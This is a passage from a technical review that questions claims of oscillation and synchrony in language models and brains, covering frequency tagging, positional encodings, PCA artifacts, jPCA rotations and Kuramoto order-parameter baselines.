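They then analyzed recordings from electrodes inside the auditory cortex of 18 people with epilepsy. At rest, the main rhythm was at 6–9 Hz, with no theta or low-gamma peaks. While the patients listened to a ten-minute story, 28 of 305 neural sources showed theta-gamma coupling. In 25 of those 28, past values of the speech envelope helped predict the neural signal. None of the 305 sources helped predict the envelope.

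This is good evidence that speech drives most of the coupling in early auditory cortex, but it does not exclude a contribution from the cortex. López-Madrona and colleagues point out that tissue with no rhythm at rest can still resonate, responding most strongly at certain frequencies. One source also still showed coupling at 100–150 Hz even when the narrator was a woman with a voice pitch of 189 Hz.

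A simple formula shows why a driven system can look like a generator. If a linear system responds to frequency f with strength H(f), then

P_out(f) = |H(f)|² P_in(f)

A peak in the input's frequency spectrum reappears in the output unless the system blocks that frequency. Neural networks are nonlinear, so they can also add harmonics at frequencies where the input has no peak. Finding no matching peak in the text is therefore not enough to show that a network generates its own rhythm.

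### Sentences at a fixed rate

Some experiments deliberately build a rhythm into the input, a method called frequency tagging. In 2016 the neuroscientist Nai Ding and colleagues played people one-syllable words at four per second. Every two words formed a phrase and every four formed a sentence, and the listeners' brain activity had peaks at the phrase rate of 2 Hz and the sentence rate of 1 Hz.

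An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, applied frequency tagging to GPT-2, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. They joined four-word English sentences such as "fat rat sensed fear", or four-syllable Chinese ones, into a continuous text and recorded the activations of MLP neurons. They averaged the tokens in each word or syllable into one value, which guards against tokenisation effects. They treated four values as one second, so 1 Hz means one cycle per four words or syllables, and 2 Hz is the highest frequency the series can show.

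An and colleagues classed a neuron as a sentence or phrase neuron if it passed two tests. First, its component at 1 or 2 Hz had to fall outside the range that covered 95% of 1,000 random reorderings of its activations. Second, that component had to be stronger for the original text than for a control text with the words shuffled within each sentence, and the difference had to exceed the average across neurons by two standard deviations.

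All six models had both kinds of neuron. Together, they made up to 27% of a layer in Gemma and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. But the second test uses a relative threshold, so it would select some neurons from almost any network. If values followed a bell curve, 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean.

The peaks do not correspond neatly to sentences and phrases. Most of the English sentences consist of an adjective, a noun, a verb and a noun, so very different units can produce them:

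| What the unit responds to | Activation on the four words | Peak at 1 Hz | Peak at 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0, 1, 0, 1 | No | Yes |
| Verbs | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Last word of the sentence | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Every word of the first phrase | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No |

A unit that only detects nouns would look like a phrase neuron, and one that distinguishes the first phrase from the second would look like a sentence neuron.

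This objection is well known in brain research. In *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension*, Frank and Yang (2018) predicted the brain spectra with a model that represents individual words but never combines them into phrases or sentences. The dispute continues, and *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension* takes the opposite side, as its title indicates.

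An and colleagues added their shuffled control because of Frank and Yang's result. But shuffling the words removes both the grammar and the regular positions of nouns and verbs, so it cannot show which of them caused the peaks. A better control would reorder every sentence in the same way, as in "rat fat fear sensed", to break the grammar but keep each word class in a fixed position. If the peaks remained, grammar would not be needed to explain them.

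In natural text with eight-word sentences, the peaks were at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz. With nine-word sentences, they moved to about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. An and colleagues suggest linguistic sources for these peaks, including half-sentence "breath groups" and three-word phrases, although they also mention harmonics. Harmonics are enough to explain the peaks, because the peaks for nine-word sentences are at exactly one, two, three and four cycles per sentence, whereas a true two-word rhythm would have stayed at 2 Hz.

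The method's advantages are that it needs no trained classifier, examines every neuron separately and applies the same analysis to models and brains. An and colleagues also recorded from electrodes in the brains of 26 Chinese speakers. In the models, layers with many sentence neurons also had many phrase neurons, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.99. In the brain, the shares of sentence and phrase channels were not significantly correlated across regions. The listeners and the models received different sentences with a similar structure, so the rates built into the sentences can't alone explain this contrast. However, the high correlations in the models may partly reflect harmonics, because any neuron that responds once per sentence can have peaks at both the sentence and phrase rates.

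A peak at a built-in rate shows that a neuron's activation depends on something that varies within the sentence, but not that the neuron represents grammar. The peaks moved with sentence length, which suggests that the network would not oscillate without the text.

### Waves from position encodings

Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so designers add information about position. The original transformer adds fixed waves to each token's vector before the first layer. At position n, the waves for coordinate pair i are the sine and cosine of n/10000^(2i/d), where d is the length of the vector. Their periods range from 6.3 tokens to almost 63,000. A spectrum of the residual stream can therefore show these waves even before training. GPT-2 instead learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions. Any wave in those vectors is learned, but it is the same for every text.

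Many newer models use rotary encoding, which multiplies where the older method adds. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) notes that earlier frequency analyses of sinusoidal encodings therefore do not fully describe it. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. Rotary encoding groups the coordinates of both vectors into pairs and, at position n, rotates pair i by an angle nθ_i, where

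θ_i = base^(−2i/d)

and d is now the number of coordinates in one head. Pair i completes a full turn every 2π/θ_i tokens. With a base of 10,000 and d = 128, pair 0 has a period of 6.3 tokens and pair 32 has a period of 628. Eight of the 64 pairs have frequencies between 0.05 and 0.15 cycles per token. (These are waves over position, unlike the periodic codes that some networks learn for the values of numbers.)

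Rotary encoding can add these waves to the residual stream only indirectly, through the attention scores. The rotations of a query and a key combine so that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens, through cosines with frequencies θ_i (Ruscio and Silvestri, 2024, *Beyond position*). Suppose a head attends to the title of a document and the head's queries stay similar from token to token. As later tokens get further from the title, the score rises and falls, and so does the amount of information from the title that the head adds to the residual stream. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) describes evidence that some heads use the fast rotations to attend by position.

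Activations can also depend on position without any positional encoding, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head attends to all of them equally, its output at token n is the average of the first n values. Even when those values are independent, the outputs at tokens 100 and 200 have a correlation of √(100/200) ≈ 0.71, which could easily be mistaken for long memory.

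Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how absolute position affects attention in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* They fitted each head's attention with an arbitrary function of the distance between tokens, then tested whether absolute position explained any more of the variance. In the most affected heads, it explained a further 5% of the variance in Llama-3.2-1B, 11% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 24% in Mistral-7B. The average effect in Llama was about the same for random tokens as for natural text, so it does not depend on meaning. The effect was strongest in the first five tokens and small after the first 25, so in most spectra it would appear as a drift at the start. Discarding the first 25 tokens would remove much of it.

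*Beyond Position* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, has a similar problem with interpretation. They computed spectra of attention patterns over token positions and found that frequencies below 0.125 cycles per token held 60–80% of the power in trained models. They describe this as the backbone of a multi-scale, wavelet-like organisation that emerges during training. But in Pythia-6.9B the share was already 77% before training, fell to 43% by step 1,000 and ended at 60%, so training added power at higher frequencies. The share starts high because an untrained head attends almost evenly, and a flat pattern has nearly all of its power at the lowest frequencies.

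They also argue that rotary encoding makes attention patterns unusually stable when the length of the text changes. They base this on a comparison of Llama with T5, BERT and GPT-2, which differ in many other ways. The comparison also lists GPT-2 as having no position encoding, although the standard model has a learned one. For the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, a rotary model, the paper gives the sensitivity to halving the text as both 0.740 and 0.062. The value for T5 is 0.627, which falls between the two, so the conclusion depends on which figure is right.

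### Two recurrent networks

Recurrent networks carry a state from one step to the next, so they can keep oscillating without a rhythmic input. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to watch a video and mark every fourth frame. Most of the 256 hidden units in the agent's LSTM memory oscillated at 0.25 cycles per frame.

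Several results suggest that the agent learned this rhythm. Agents with the same architecture that trained on intervals of two, three or five frames oscillated at the matching frequencies. The rhythm continued when the video was blank, and the agent earned the maximum reward of 5. In a version of the task with a red frame as the starting signal, strong oscillations at about 0.25 cycles per frame appeared only after that frame.

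The peak alone would have been weak evidence. The agent chooses its actions from the hidden state, so any agent that marks every fourth frame of a blank video must have a hidden state that changes with that period. A counter that resets after four frames would produce the same period, and Pednekar and colleagues mention an earlier study that found counter-like units in a similar agent. The standard episode had only 20 frames, or five cycles, which is too short to show that the oscillation would continue indefinitely.

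Agents trained on blank, constant or random frames failed to learn the task. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that learning the task requires coherent video, even though performing it does not. But they trained only one agent on each type of frame, so the failures could be due to chance.

In state space models, a different type of recurrent network, the rhythm can be present from the start. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, used a model whose state h follows

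h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

where x is the input. The matrix A is diagonal with complex entries, so each unit evolves independently. After an input, a unit with entry −a + iω follows a decaying wave, e^(−at) cos(ωt + φ). The designer therefore chooses the initial frequencies when setting A.

Lu and colleagues mainly used HiPPO, which sets the state matrix A so that the state stores a compressed history of the input. One variant they tested gives unit n the entry −1/2 + iπn in A. Before the network processes any input, we can predict from this entry that the unit will oscillate at n/2 cycles per unit of model time.

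One study trained agents to identify the longest of three stimuli, separated by delays of 30 steps. During the delays, different units peaked at different moments, much like the "time cells" found in the hippocampus. In networks initialized with HiPPO, these peaks covered 13.7 of the 30 steps before training and 13.5 afterwards. Training changed the state matrix A by only about 9% in these networks, compared with 115% in networks that started with random values.

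The agents did not need the pattern to do the task either. HiPPO agents were 88.1% accurate, while agents with random starting values reached 86.9% with peaks at only 2.6 of the 30 steps. Agents that began with purely real entries in A, and so no oscillation, reached 86.8%. Starting values with evenly spaced frequencies covered 21 steps before training, but agents that began with them reached only 65.6%.

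A rhythm that comes from initialisation can still be useful. When Lu and colleagues lengthened the delay to 100 steps and retrained only the output layer, the HiPPO agents recovered much of their accuracy, but the randomly initialised ones did not. Removing the slowly oscillating units from trained HiPPO agents sharply reduced accuracy, while removing about 20 of the fastest had little effect. In these agents, training mostly changed how the network used rhythms it already had.

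### Separating the sources

The easiest control is to analyze the input itself. A researcher can turn the text into series that mark punctuation, word starts or word length, and compute their spectra in the same way as for the activations. The researcher can also analyze the transformer's token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before adding position or context. These depend only on the token, so later computation isn't needed to explain a peak that is just as strong in them.

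Changing the text's timing is a stronger test than looking for matching peaks. If a researcher lengthens every sentence from 8 to 12 tokens, a rhythm that follows the sentences should move from 1/8 to 1/12 of a cycle per token, while one that depends only on position should keep the same frequency. Shuffling also helps, but the type of shuffle matters. In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021), GPT-2 activations for the original sentences predicted brain activity better than activations for random words, unrelated sentences of matching length, or the original sentences with their words shuffled. The unrelated sentences are particularly useful because they remain grammatical, whereas shuffled text is also much harder for a model to predict, which can change its activations for other reasons.

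To find waves that come from position, a researcher can average a unit's value at each position over many unrelated texts. The effects of content mostly cancel, and whatever depends only on position remains. Changing the position encoding tests the cause more directly. In a rotary model with d = 128, raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 lengthens the period of dimension pair 32 from 628 to about 4,440 tokens but leaves pair 0 at 6.3. However, such changes also disturb a trained model. When Ruscio and colleagues switched off the rotations in their 2026 study, the influence of absolute position on attention at least doubled. Training matched models with different encodings would be a cleaner test but would take much more compute.

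Comparisons between conditions need identical text. If a model solves a puzzle in one condition and recalls a fact in the other, the two texts will usually differ in punctuation, sentence length and vocabulary. A researcher can instead use the same passage in both conditions, put a different instruction of equal length before it in each, and analyze only the passage. If the model writes its own answers, the researcher can save each answer and feed it back under both instructions.

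## Do loops and waves in principal components show oscillation?

A language model's activations have thousands of coordinates, so researchers often compress them to two or three, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), before looking for patterns. When data change smoothly, PCA returns waves, and plotting one wave against another gives arcs and loops, even if nothing in the system oscillates.

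### How PCA turns smoothness into waves

PCA starts with a table X that has one row per moment (a layer, token or training step) and one column per coordinate, with each column's mean subtracted. The first principal component is the direction in which the rows vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. Projecting the rows onto a component gives its time course, with one value per moment. Up to scale, these time courses are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, whose entries measure the similarity of each pair of moments.

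When nearby moments are similar and distant ones are not, the first component's time course usually has opposite signs at the start and the end. The second has to be uncorrelated with the first, so it has one sign in the middle and the opposite sign at both ends. Each later time course changes sign one more time than the one before. If similarity depends only on how far apart two moments are, the time courses approach exact sinusoids as the series gets longer.

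In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) called these waves "phantom oscillations" and traced them to smoothness and to shifts in time or space. Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that very different datasets can give similar components, so a component's shape is weak evidence of where it came from.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of shifts with a short calculation. Suppose every neuron has the same bump-shaped response z(t), scaled by a_i and shifted by a small time τ_i. Then

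y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

When units show the same bump of activity z at slightly different times, the first principal component is the bump and the second is close to its derivative z′, which rises and then dips like one cycle of a wave. In brain data, these timing differences can arise because researchers pool neurons from different sessions. In a transformer, they would arise if some units responded to a word and others responded one token later.

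### The random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the components of a process with no rhythm at all. At each step, a random walk adds an independent random vector to its position:

x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t)

They assume far more dimensions than steps, so the random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Subtracting each position from the next recovers the independent steps, which makes the similarity matrix the inverse of a very simple one, with 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side. For a walk of n steps, its eigenvalues are

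λ_k = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component accounts for 61%, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A walk through thousands of dimensions therefore looks almost two-dimensional. The time course of component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), which completes k/2 cycles over the walk.

Plotting two sinusoids against each other produces a Lissajous curve. The first two components give a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The second and third give a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

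The waves remain even if a restoring force pulls the walk back towards a centre. For example, many independent copies of the short-memory series x(t) = 0.9x(t−1) + noise would have sinusoidal components, although the slowest ones would hold less of the variance than in a pure random walk.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied the problem because researchers were using PCA to plot the path of a network's weights during training. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* mentions that one such plot showed Lissajous curves that its author found hard to explain, and that a 1994 book on human genetics had reported similar periodic effects. For a linear model and the image network ResNet-50-v2, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the components' variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. In such a walk, the first component follows the direction of drift and the rest behave as they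 would without drift. Training is not aimless, so the resemblance means that these plots reveal little about how it works.

According to the formula, the second component of a random walk completes one cycle over the recording, whether that is 32 steps or 320. Researchers can therefore test whether a wave is an artifact by repeating the analysis on half the series. The period of an artifact should halve, while that of a real rhythm should stay the same.

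### Trajectories through the residual stream

The residual stream is also a running sum, like the random walk. The updates in a trained model are neither independent nor equal in size, so the exact percentages may not hold, but neighbouring sums still share nearly all their terms.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated the residual stream as a dynamical system, an approach inspired by neuroscience. They recorded the stream in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, mostly using 1,000 samples. They read it before attention and before the MLP in each of the 32 layers, so each of its 4,096 coordinates, which they call units, had a series of 64 values. They mention similar preliminary results for Gemma 2 but do not show them.

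One of their main findings is continuity. Across samples, a unit's values at successive readings had correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlations rose with depth. They consider this unexpected because the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture singles out its individual coordinates. But a running sum has continuity in any basis. If it consists of k independent terms of equal variance, its correlation with the next sum is

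√(k / (k+1))

Simple addition would give correlations of 0.71 for k = 1, 0.87 for k = 3 and 0.98 for k = 30, so it would produce both the high correlations and their rise. A large starting vector would raise the early values further.

Fernando and Guitchounts also report that units trace "unstable periodic orbits", which in dynamical systems theory are repeating paths that a system leaves after the slightest disturbance. They plotted each unit's activation against its gradient, the rate at which the activation changes across layers, and counted how many full turns the path's direction made. The average was 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers 1,000 times per unit.

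Almost any series rotates in a plot of this kind. The path moves right when the gradient is positive and left when it is negative, so a series that rises and falls irregularly tends to go round clockwise. For a random walk with Gaussian steps, if the gradient at each layer is half the difference between the next value and the previous one, the path turns by an average of √2/8, or 0.177, of a full circle per step. A series of 64 values has 62 such turns, or about 11 rotations in total. Unequal steps would change the figure somewhat, but a running sum of random updates can clearly rotate about as much as the measured units did.

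The shuffle does not rule this out. Calculating the gradients first and then shuffling the activation-gradient pairs gives zero, because the gradient no longer predicts the next movement. Shuffling the activations first and then recalculating the gradients produces rotation even in the shuffled series. The reported value suggests that Fernando and Guitchounts used the first procedure, which shows that the order of the layers matters but not that any path repeats. They ran no control with a random walk or an untrained network.

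They also reduced the residual stream to two dimensions, using PCA and a neural network trained to compress each vector to two numbers and reconstruct it. The average path curved through the early layers, then straightened and took longer jumps. The random walk predicts a curved path, and a smooth path would also tend to stay smooth after the neural network compresses it. A sum of equal steps does not explain the longer jumps, but they agree with a direct measurement in the full space, where the updates grew most steeply in the last third of the model.

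The mutual information between successive readings, a measure of any statistical dependence between them, fell sharply in the early layers. The paper's formula for it adds up probability densities without multiplying them by the size of a grid cell. Densities fall as values spread out, so if the code follows that formula, the estimate could fall just because activations grow with depth. A real fall would also seem to go beyond a running sum, because for Gaussian variables mutual information rises with correlation.

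In the most informative experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts used a single prompt, moved the residual stream to points on a grid in the plane of the first two components, and followed it over the next 12 readings. The path recovered better after shifts at layers 7, 15 and 23 than after shifts at layer 0 or 31. A plain running sum would not recover, because adding the same updates to a displaced vector leaves it displaced by the same amount, so later updates must have depended on the displacement.

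This is some evidence of self-correction, although the paper places it in the lower layers in its summary and in the middle layers in its results. The intervention was also drastic, because it rebuilt each displaced vector from two components and an overall average, erasing everything else the model had computed at that point. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from another text, both of which would keep the model closer to its usual states.

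### Rotations in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued about rotations in neural activity for more than a decade. In 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys rotates briefly during a reach, even though the movement itself is not rhythmic. They proposed that the cortex works as a dynamical system, in which preparation sets the starting state and the activity that drives the muscles unfolds from it.

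Ordinary PCA does not look for rotation, so they developed a method called jPCA. It averages each neuron's firing rate over repeated reaches of the same type, reduces the population to its first six principal components, and fits

dx/dt = Mx, with Mᵀ = −M

where x holds the six components. The condition on M makes its eigenvalues purely imaginary, so the fitted system can only rotate. In two dimensions, it reduces to motion in a circle at a constant speed. jPCA then selects the plane with the fastest fitted rotation. To judge how well rotation describes the data, Churchland and colleagues compared this fit with one that allowed any matrix M.

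Across nine datasets, the selected plane accounted for an average of 28% of the variance. Activity rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, including opposite ones, and completed about 1 to 1.5 cycles. The restricted fit was nearly as good as the unrestricted one, but it was much worse for simulated neurons that encoded the hand's velocity or other features of the movement. Rotation was no faster during fast reaches than during slow ones, which is hard to explain if the neurons only track the hand.

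Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalyzed some of these data and found a simpler pattern, in which the neurons reached peak activity in roughly the same order on every type of reach. They then simulated 218 neurons with bell-shaped responses, each peaking a millisecond after the one before. Response strengths were random, and the simulation included no other properties of motor cortex.

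At first jPCA returned only noise, because by default it subtracts the average response across conditions, and the simulated conditions were so similar that little remained. When half the conditions started 150 milliseconds later, jPCA produced circles. Simulated neurons that all peaked at the same time gave no circles, even with varied starting times.

A sequence, in which neurons peak one after another, can also be a rotation. If one neuron follows a sine and another a cosine, they peak a quarter of a cycle apart, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, found such sequences, or travelling waves, in several datasets with rotations. They also showed that projection can distort a path so much that it appears to turn the other way. Whether a whole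 set of conditions rotates together also depends on how the variation across conditions relates to the variation within each one.

Defenders of the dynamical account accept that simple models can produce rotations. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* obtained rotations from simulated neurons that only represent movement but peak in a consistent order, and still favoured a dynamical system for the real data. Its shuffles preserved more of the data's structure than the original shuffles did. Later work went further by using tensor maximum entropy surrogates, which are artificial datasets that preserve several basic correlations at once. Kuzmina and colleagues report that this test supported structure beyond those correlations.

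Even then, the rotation need not come from a circuit that runs by itself. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found rotations in both motor and somatosensory cortex while monkeys corrected for a push on the arm. Artificial networks trained for that study also showed rotations, with or without internal recurrent connections. Rotation is therefore compatible with several mechanisms, and the best evidence for the dynamical account comes from its more specific predictions, such as a constant speed.

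The same ambiguity would arise in a language model. Suppose different units respond to the subject, verb and object of a sentence. Over many sentences with that word order, their activations would peak in sequence, and jPCA could find a rotation that only reflects the word order. Changing the word order would test this, because the peaks should then change order too.

### An angle that hardly varies

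*Geometric Phase Extraction from Transformer Hidden States* (Sato, 2026) looked for phase in nine language models. On GPT-2, the standard pipeline of PCA, a band-pass filter and a Hilbert transform gave a coherence of about 0.12, which Sato considers indistinguishable from noise. Sato then skipped the filter and took the angle of each activation vector in the plane of the first two components, φ = atan2(z₂, z₁). Coherence rose to between 0.93 and 0.98 for most models of GPT-2's type.

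Coherence here is the length of the average of N unit arrows pointing at the angles φ_j:

R = |Σ e^(iφ_j)| / N

R is 1 if all the angles are equal and close to zero if they are spread evenly around the circle. But angles can also bunch together without a cycle. If the points form a round cloud whose centre is three standard deviations from the origin, they all lie in roughly the same direction and R is 0.94. At five standard deviations, R is 0.98.

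PCA normally subtracts the mean, which would remove such an offset from the data used to fit the components, but a few outliers can still make R large. Suppose one token out of 50 has an enormous activation. It determines the first component and lies far out on one side, while the other 49 cluster on the opposite side. If they all lie close to that axis, R = (49 − 1)/50 = 0.96. If one direction dominates but the points are split equally between its two sides, the arrows cancel and R is close to zero.

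Sato's other results fit this explanation. The first two components accounted for 96% of the variance in GPT-2 but only 16% in GPT-1, which Sato attributes mainly to the position of layer normalisation, which rescales activation vectors. GPT-1 rescales the running sum after each addition, while GPT-2 rescales only the copy that each attention or MLP block reads, so a few coordinates of the sum can grow very large. For models with less concentrated variance, Sato widened the filter's band from 0.05–0.25 to 0.01–0.45, and coherence across all nine models was between 0.60 and 0.94. The wider band admits slower components, including drifts, and a phase calculated from this mixture no longer describes the position within a single cycle.

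If the angles come from successive tokens, a steady rotation would spread them around the whole circle and make R almost zero. R also does not depend on the order of the tokens, so a high value cannot be evidence of a rhythm across the tokens.

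## Is phase synchrony between units more than independent signals would give?

Sato's coherence R, the length of an average arrow, is also the standard measure of synchrony between units. Here, each arrow points in the direction of one unit's instantaneous phase, and researchers average the arrows of many units at one moment. Random phases almost never cancel exactly, so R is above zero and fluctuates even when the units are independent. The size of this effect depends mainly on the number of units.

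### The Kuramoto order parameter

The measure comes from a model by the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto. Each of N oscillators has a phase ψ and a natural frequency ω, and they all pull on each other with strength K:

dψ_i/dt = ω_i + (K/N) Σ_j sin(ψ_j − ψ_i)

Farid mentions metronomes on a freely rolling board, which synchronize through the board's small movements. In the Kuramoto model, collective synchrony appears once the coupling strength K exceeds a critical value set by the spread of the oscillators' natural frequencies. The Kuramoto order parameter R(t) measures this synchrony with the same formula as Sato's R, but applied to the phases of all N oscillators at time t.

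A simplified form of attention, in which tokens are points on a circle that move from layer to layer, follows almost the same equation as the Kuramoto model. Farid explains that it differs in having no natural frequencies and in making tokens that are already aligned pull harder on each other. But software can compute R from any set of series, coupled or not, and R means little without N, the number of series. R is the length of the average of N unit vectors, which is typically about 1/√N when the vectors are unrelated. Farid's value of 0.19 for the token vectors entering an untrained GPT-2 is about what 28 unrelated vectors would give.

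### What independent phases give

If N phases are independent and every direction is equally likely, the horizontal part of the average arrow is the mean of N cosines and the vertical part is the mean of N sines. Each has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/(2N). For large N, both are close to normally distributed, so R follows a Rayleigh distribution, with

mean ≈ √(π/4N), standard deviation ≈ √((1 − π/4)/N)

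*Mean-field approach to finite-size fluctuations in the Kuramoto-Sakaguchi model* (Omel'chenko and Gottwald, 2025) derives both formulas. *Signature of glassy dynamics in dynamic modes decompositions* (2025) derives the same mean and calls it a noise floor, because synchrony that decays towards it soon becomes impossible to track.

For small N, the formulas are only approximate. *Short walk adventures* (2018) studies an equivalent problem, the distance from the start after N steps of length 1 in random directions, and gives an exact integral for its moments. That distance is N times R, so the exact values are easy to compare with the approximation:

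| Number of phases | Mean of R | Standard deviation of R | Standard deviation from the large-N formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.114 | 0.116 |
| 128 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

The brain-imaging paper *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species* describes R as nearly zero when the phases are independent, but with 16 independent signals R would average 0.22.

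A value at this floor does not prove that the units are independent. Omel'chenko and Gottwald simulated 1,000 oscillators and found that R matched the formulas even when the oscillators were coupled, as long as the coupling was well below the critical strength. R can also be low when oscillators are perfectly locked. *Metastability induced by non-reciprocal adaptive couplings in Kuramoto models* describes oscillators that split into two groups half a cycle apart. If the groups are equal in size, their arrows cancel and R is zero, so the paper tracks another order parameter, which equals 1 in this state. Units in a neural network that respond to the same words with opposite signs would cancel in the same way.

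The brain model in *Quantitative evaluation of simulated functional brain networks in graph theoretical analysis* has 66 coupled regions. At the coupling strength that best reproduced real patterns of correlation between regions, the global synchrony R in one snapshot was 0.1, close to the average of 0.11 expected from 66 independent phases. The simulated correlations still matched the real ones with r = 0.44, so the model contained structure that was not detectable from R alone.

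Measured synchrony is also above zero for two independent units. The usual measure represents the phase difference at each token as an arrow of length 1, then takes the length of the average arrow as the synchrony. For two independent noise series of 256 tokens, filtered to 0.05–0.15 cycles per token, this length is typically about 0.16. Narrowing the filter to 0.09–0.11 raises it to about a third, because the phases then change more slowly and the recording contains fewer independent values.

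### Metastability

A metastable system stays near one pattern for a while and then moves to another without settling permanently. *Metastable Chimera States in Community-Structured Oscillator Networks* (Shanahan, 2009) proposed measuring this by the variance of R over time. The variance is zero in a group that is always fully synchronized. If the group spends equal time at every level of synchrony, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, which Shanahan treats as the practical maximum.

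Shanahan simulated eight communities of 32 oscillators. In a typical run in the metastable regime, the variance of phase synchrony averaged 0.054, about eight times the 0.0067 expected from 32 independent phases. Fluctuations this far above chance are good evidence that coordination was changing.

Shanahan also warned that the groups must be large, because two uncoupled oscillators with different frequencies drift in and out of alignment without being metastable. The R of such a pair has a variance of 0.095, above the supposed maximum.

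Many later studies use the standard deviation of R, here called M, instead of the variance. M can also rise when the level of synchrony is constant. If 128 phases vary independently but steadily favour one direction, so that R averages 0.3, M is about 0.06 instead of 0.041. M is therefore much easier to interpret alongside the mean of R.

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *A three-component dynamical index of consciousness-related neural organisation*, use M as part of an index for EEG. They simulated nine brain states with 16 channels each. In a single run of the "non-conscious" state, which had no coupling between channels, M was 0.112, almost exactly the chance level of 0.114. It was 0.242 in simulated wakefulness, where the channels were coupled, and 0.001 in a simulated seizure, where a shared drive kept them in step. M can therefore detect changing coordination between channels, but a value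 near 0.11 from 16 channels is not evidence of it.

M was less useful in real recordings from 30 sleepers, where it distinguished wakefulness from two stages of sleep with AUROCs of 60% and 62%. The recordings had only two channels, which, as Ugail and Howard point out, reduces R to a measure of the phase lag between them.

### 128 channels of GPT-2

In their earlier study of GPT-2-medium, Ugail and Howard compared five conditions, with 15 trials each. In three, the intact model worked through structured reasoning, produced forced repetition or sampled its words at a high temperature. In the other two, they pruned some of its attention heads or added noise to its weights. In each trial, they recorded activations over 256 tokens from 128 randomly chosen channels, spread over layers 1, 4, 7 and 10.

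They filtered each channel to 0.05–0.15 cycles per token, computed R at every token, and called the standard deviation of those values M. They also estimated each channel's Hurst exponent and scored it with a bell-shaped function that peaks at a chosen optimum. Their composite index weights this score and M equally, after z-scoring both across trials (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation).

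| Condition | Hurst exponent | M | Composite index (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Forced repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| High-temperature sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Pruned heads | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Noise in the weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

The level of M that Ugail and Howard report is no evidence of coordination between the channels. The formula for 128 independent phases gives 0.041, and all five conditions are within 0.002 of that. Putting 128 unrelated noise series through the same filter would give practically the same value. Ugail and Howard interpret the 0.041 for structured reasoning as substantial variability in synchrony, but their table has no chance baseline.

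A simple check would be to recompute M with fewer channels. If M only reflects the finite number of phases, it should double to about 0.08 when a quarter of the channels remain. If large groups of channels move in and out of synchrony together, M should change much less. Ugail and Howard repeated their analysis with 32 and 64 channels, but they report the z-scored index, which hides any change in the level of M. The mean of R would be another check, since independent phases would give 0.078.

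The small differences between conditions could still be real and need a separate test. Omel'chenko and Gottwald show that, for independent oscillators, fluctuations of the average arrow become uncorrelated over time, at a rate set by the spread of frequencies. For frequencies spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15 cycles per token, the correlation reaches zero after ten tokens, so a trial of 256 tokens contains only about 26 independent values of R. Chance alone would make M vary by about 0.005 from trial to trial. The difference between two averages of 15 trials would have a standard error of about 0.002, as large as the biggest difference in the table.

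This estimate assumes independent channels, but real activations share inputs. A better test would compare each condition with surrogate data that keep each channel's spectrum but remove the alignment between channels. If the differences between conditions persisted in the surrogates, they would come from the spectra of individual channels rather than from synchrony.

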